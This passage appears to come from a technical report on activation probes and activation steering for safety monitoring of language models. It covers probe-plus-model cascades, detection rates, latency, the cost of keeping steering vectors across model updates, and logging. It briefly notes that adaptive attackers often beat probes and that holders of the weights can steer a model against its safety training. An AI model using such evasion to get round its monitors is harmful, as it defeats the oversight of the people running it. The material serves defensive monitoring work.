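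Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining a probe that has two thresholds with a language model. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to the language model. It sent fewer than 10 percent of requests to the language model, yet it missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

Probes also fail when conditions change. Those trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones until Kramár and colleagues redesigned them, and attackers who adapted to the probes still often succeeded. But a probe's mistake does not change the model's answer by itself, whereas steering alters the answer immediately. A system that uses a probe can therefore run a second check before acting on the probe's result.

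Testing a probe also takes less compute than testing steering. A developer can store activations from a million requests and try a hundred thresholds on them without running the model again. To try a hundred steering strengths, the developer has to generate a hundred new sets of answers, because each strength can change the text the model continues from.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token a 501-billion-parameter model processes or generates. When both were set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages and a language model that read the text detected 72.7 percent. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced tokens generated per second by only 0.6 percent, although it ran on an additional graphics processor.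 A probe like this could also control when steering is applied.

### What it takes to run steering

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so a developer must have the weights or be the company that serves the model. Anyone who has the weights can also steer the model against its safety training.

Simple steering slows a model only slightly. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) reports that its method, which rescales each token's activation, reduced output speed by about 0.9 to 4.0 percent. More elaborate methods can slow a model much more. In tests on two Gemma models, *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that a network that computes a new vector for each request made the initial processing of the prompt take more than three times as long, but added no time per token after that. These tests handled one request at a time, so the slowdown could be different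 in a busy service.

Steering poses additional engineering problems at scale. Large services often split each layer's calculations across several processors, and *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open-source steering libraries do not yet address this set-up. Large services also process many users' requests together, so the software must apply the right vector to each one. If steering edits the prompt's activations, the service cannot reuse stored results from an unsteered copy of the same prompt. Building the edit into the weights avoids some of this work, but the edit then applies to everyone who uses that copy of the model.

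*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors as model-dependent, so a model update creates more work. An old vector can run on the new version without an error message and have the wrong effect. Developers should therefore keep the examples and code that produced the vector, so that they can rebuild it before they recalibrate. They should include this work when they compare steering with prompting, since a prompt also needs new tests after an update but doesn't require a new vector.

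Ordinary logs record the prompt and the answer, which don't show whether steering took place. A useful log would also record the versions of the model and vector, the layers and strength, the gate's score, and the tokens at which steering switched on. When a user reports a bad answer, the developer can then run the same request with and without steering to find out whether steering caused it. If the model samples its words at random, this takes several runs of each.
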